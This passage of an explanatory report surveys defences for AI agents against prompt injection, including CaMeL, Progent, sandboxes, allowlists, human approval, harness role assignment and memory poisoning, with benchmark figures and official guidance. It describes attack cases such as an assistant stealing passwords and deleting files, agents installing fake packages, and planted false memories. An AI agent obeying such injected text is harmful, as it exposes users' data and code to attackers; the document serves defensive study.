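CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, makes this separation stricter. The planning model writes a program based only on the user's request and the tool descriptions. CaMeL runs the program, sends outside text to the reading model and records where each value came from. Before a tool call, it can check those records against a policy, such as a rule against emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Outside text can supply a value or determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step.

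For the payment library, the program might search for the documentation, have the reader extract the package name, and then install the package itself. A hostile page couldn't make the agent email the shop's keys, because the program contains no such step. But if a tutorial gave a false package name, the agent would still install that package, because the program uses whatever name the reader finds. A policy could forbid the installer to use names taken from the web, but the agent could then install only packages that the developer or the company had already approved, which would make searching less useful.

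Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any such policies. They used five models and a version of AgentDojo, a common benchmark for injection attacks, that they adapted for teams of agents. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each setup. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). Without CaMeL, the rate was already 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL involved one agent passing outside text to another as an instruction. When the researchers made agents send such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

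The researchers measured the effect on task completion using AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, the researchers cautioned against treating GPT-5.5's result of zero as evidence of general immunity.

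Other tests show how much the overhead depends on the model. CaMeL's designers ran it with OpenAI's o3, and Narisetty and colleagues report that this setup used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, on the much older GPT-4o mini. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a model that detects injections, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

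| Defence and source | Model | Successful attacks without and with the defence | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (Narisetty and colleagues) | o3 | None with CaMeL | 84% and 77% |
| CaMeL (*The Devil is in the Context*) | GPT-4o mini | 45% and 5% | 70% and 32.5% |
| PromptArmor (*The Devil is in the Context*) | GPT-4o mini | 45% and 12.5% | 70% and 75% |
| PIGuard (*AutoDojo*) | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Under 10% and 0% | 89.5% and 54.4% |

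The rows can't be ranked against each other because they come from different sets of tasks. The PIGuard row counts tasks completed when no attack was present, whereas the others count tasks completed under attack. PIGuard's zero applies only to fixed attacks. When *AutoDojo* adapted its attacks to the defence, 8.2% succeeded.

Progent is a less drastic option that leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against rules about what the task requires. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and found that it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one kind of adapted attack, so a stronger one might still succeed.

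A fixed plan works best when the user specifies what to do. *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the request was fully specified. Requests to set up a new library often leave that choice open. If the developer asks the agent to follow the setup guide, the planner can't write the steps without knowing what the guide contains.

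CaMeL's records also depend on correct labels at the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such systems trust whatever the user types. If a developer pastes in a paragraph from a website, CaMeL treats it as the developer's own request.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a restricted environment where the agent's commands run. For example, it may contain only the project folder and allow connections to only a few network addresses. A sandbox doesn't make the model less likely to obey an injection, so attack rates on benchmarks don't measure its value.

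In the ContextCrush test, an assistant stole passwords and deleted files. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have blocked access to passwords stored elsewhere on the computer. The assistant could still have deleted project files, but the developer could restore those from a backup. A network limit would have kept the data on the computer, unless it allowed connections to the site hosting the attacker's repository. Many coding agents need access to such sites for their work.

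Each exception to the sandbox makes the agent more useful but also gives stolen data another possible way out. A search tool is an exception too, because its queries leave the sandbox and could carry a password. An organisation can narrow the exceptions by letting agents install packages only from an internal store of approved ones, but its staff must then maintain that store.

Sandbox software can have flaws, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list it among the components whose failure undermines the whole system. A sandbox also doesn't check the work that leaves it. If the agent adds a malicious package to the shop's code, the package may do nothing harmful in the sandbox and then run with the real payment keys once the shop goes live.

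### Lists of allowed sites

A company can limit its agents to a list of approved websites, which stops them from opening scam pages on unknown domains, such as the fake documentation site that Zscaler found. But Chen, Toyoda and colleagues point out that approved sites also carry text from outsiders in wiki pages, comments and third-party widgets. They built a tool that adds test injections to pages on their way from approved sites to the agent, so a company can check its own agents without changing the list.

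Content feeds make such lists less useful. If an agent gets its pages through a search provider, the only network connection is to the provider, and approving that address lets in text from any site the provider covers. Approving Context7's address likewise lets in every entry that strangers have submitted. To be effective, the list has to apply to the original source of each passage, and the harness usually gets that information from the provider.

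A strict allowlist also excludes useful pages. An independent programmer's tutorial might contain the only working solution to an error, but few companies would think to approve the site in advance.

### Human approval

A harness can require a person's approval before it carries out certain tool calls. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another browser extension start some of Claude's built-in tasks, including reading the user's email. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude read the data silently. The ratings suggest that approval is worth having, but they don't measure how often users would notice something wrong and refuse.

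Approval takes time, and people who see dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them. Some requests are also hard to judge; for example, an installation command looks the same whether the package name came from the developer or from a stranger's web page. A harness that records where each value came from, as CaMeL does, could request approval only when outside text had influenced an important action, and show that text's source next to the request.

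### When the harness gives text too much authority

Companies train their models to give the most authority to messages in the system role and usually the least to tool results. The harness assigns these roles, so assigning the wrong one can undo the effect of the training. Several of the website chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied assigned the wrong role to retrieved text.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, looked for similar problems in 12 agent harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. They confirmed 282 sources of text that the harnesses load, and 183 of these (64.9%) entered in the system role, which has the highest authority. Most of the sources were things like settings, memory files and skill descriptions. Web pages normally arrive as tool results, so the 64.9% figure isn't the share of web pages that get system-level authority.

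An agent may copy text from a web page into one of those files, which the harness later loads with more authority than the page had. The researchers identified 1,761 possible ways for text to gain authority, last longer or reach more projects. In automated tests with GPT-5.5, 1,034 of them worked.

Harnesses also assign different roles to the same kind of file. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file in the user role, but Cline and OpenClaw load it in the system role. Developers can't easily find this out, so Li and colleagues want vendors to list every source a harness loads and the role it gets. They reported the problems to all 12 projects, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions that reduce the risk.

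### What remains after a session

Closing a session normally clears the text the agent has read, but many agents also save notes for later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis Forcepoint published in August 2026. In its example, an assistant reads a page about travel disruption that contains a hidden false statement naming a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and saves the statement as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that company.

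The example is hypothetical, but researchers have planted false memories in experiments. According to TechRadar, an attack called MINJA inserted text into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker sent ordinary queries to the assistant instead of planting a web page. A later paper noted that the conditions were idealised, so the rates may be lower in real products.

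Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. Wording meant to control future behaviour would raise the score, as would a company or contact the assistant had not seen before. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user decided. These measures would help less with a plain false statement about something new, because it might contain no suspicious wording and contradict nothing in memory.

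The harness can also restrict where an agent writes. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* recommends checking text before it enters memory and keeping separate stores for each user, session and organisation, so that one poisoned note doesn't reach everyone. Once the agent has read outside text, a stricter harness could require the developer to approve any change to memory, instruction files or scheduled tasks. In the Context Hub experiment, this would have shown the developer that Opus was about to add the fake package to CLAUDE.md. The developer would also have to approve many harmless notes.

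There is little evidence on how well such measures work over time. Chu surveyed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmarks that tested attacks that carry over from one session to another.

### Comparison with software packages

Developers already isolate packages in similar ways. A package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it, so some installers block these scripts unless the developer allows them. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has done this by default since version 10, released in January 2025. Build services can also run each build in a fresh environment, sometimes without network access, so that the build uses only inputs the developer listed beforehand.

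Blocking a package's install scripts is like having a model without tools read outside text, because in both cases the content arrives but can't trigger an action immediately. The protection ends when a program loads the package or an agent relies on the text. CaMeL's fixed plan is more like a build with listed inputs, but a developer can usually list a build's inputs beforehand, while an agent searches the web because it doesn't yet know what it will find.

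Isolation is less effective against false information than against malicious code. A sandbox can block the actions a malicious package relies on, such as reading a password file or contacting a server, but a false statement can cause harm through actions the agent is allowed to take. Suppose a tutorial wrongly says that a payment library checks the price of each order automatically. The agent writes code that doesn't check the price, and customers can then change what they pay. A sandbox or fixed plan would not prevent this, because the agent wrote the code in a folder where it has permission to write. The developer would have to catch the mistake by testing the code or checking the tutorial against the official manual.

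### Official guidance

The nonprofit OWASP publishes two widely used lists of security risks that cover agents. The list for agentic applications (OWASP (2025)) has separate entries for supply chain weaknesses and for poisoned memory and context. OWASP updated the other list, for applications built on language models, in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Excessive agency, which covers agents with more access or independence than they need, is third and supply chain risks are fourth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

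*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend, summarises the opening advice of OWASP's list as building systems in which nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. For prompt injection, Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists separating inputs, limiting tools and requiring human approval for important actions. OWASP's list (OWASP, 2026) links its risks to NIST's frameworks, which helps organisations that already use them. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

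On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). TechInformed reports that it recommends trusted registries, lists of approved tools, and software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a system. The guidance also advises operators to monitor what agents read from and write to memory. A software bill of materials would show that an agent uses a particular search service, but not which passages the service delivered.

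Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* describes two further recommendations that would need adapting for content feeds. One is to place a filter between the user and the AI, but a filter there would miss hostile text arriving through a tool. The other is to require several agents to agree before a risky action, but this would help less if they all read the same poisoned feed, because they could all make the same mistake.

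Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection and to doubt any product that claims to stop it. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* reports that the centre also wants AI supply chains to become more resilient. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failures may reveal the attack. With a public feed, though, an attacker can practise on their own agent first, so a customer might see only the successful attempt.

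David C says that a language model may be the wrong choice for an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The shop could still let an agent write its payment code while a person chooses the package and the live payment keys stay out of the agent's reach.
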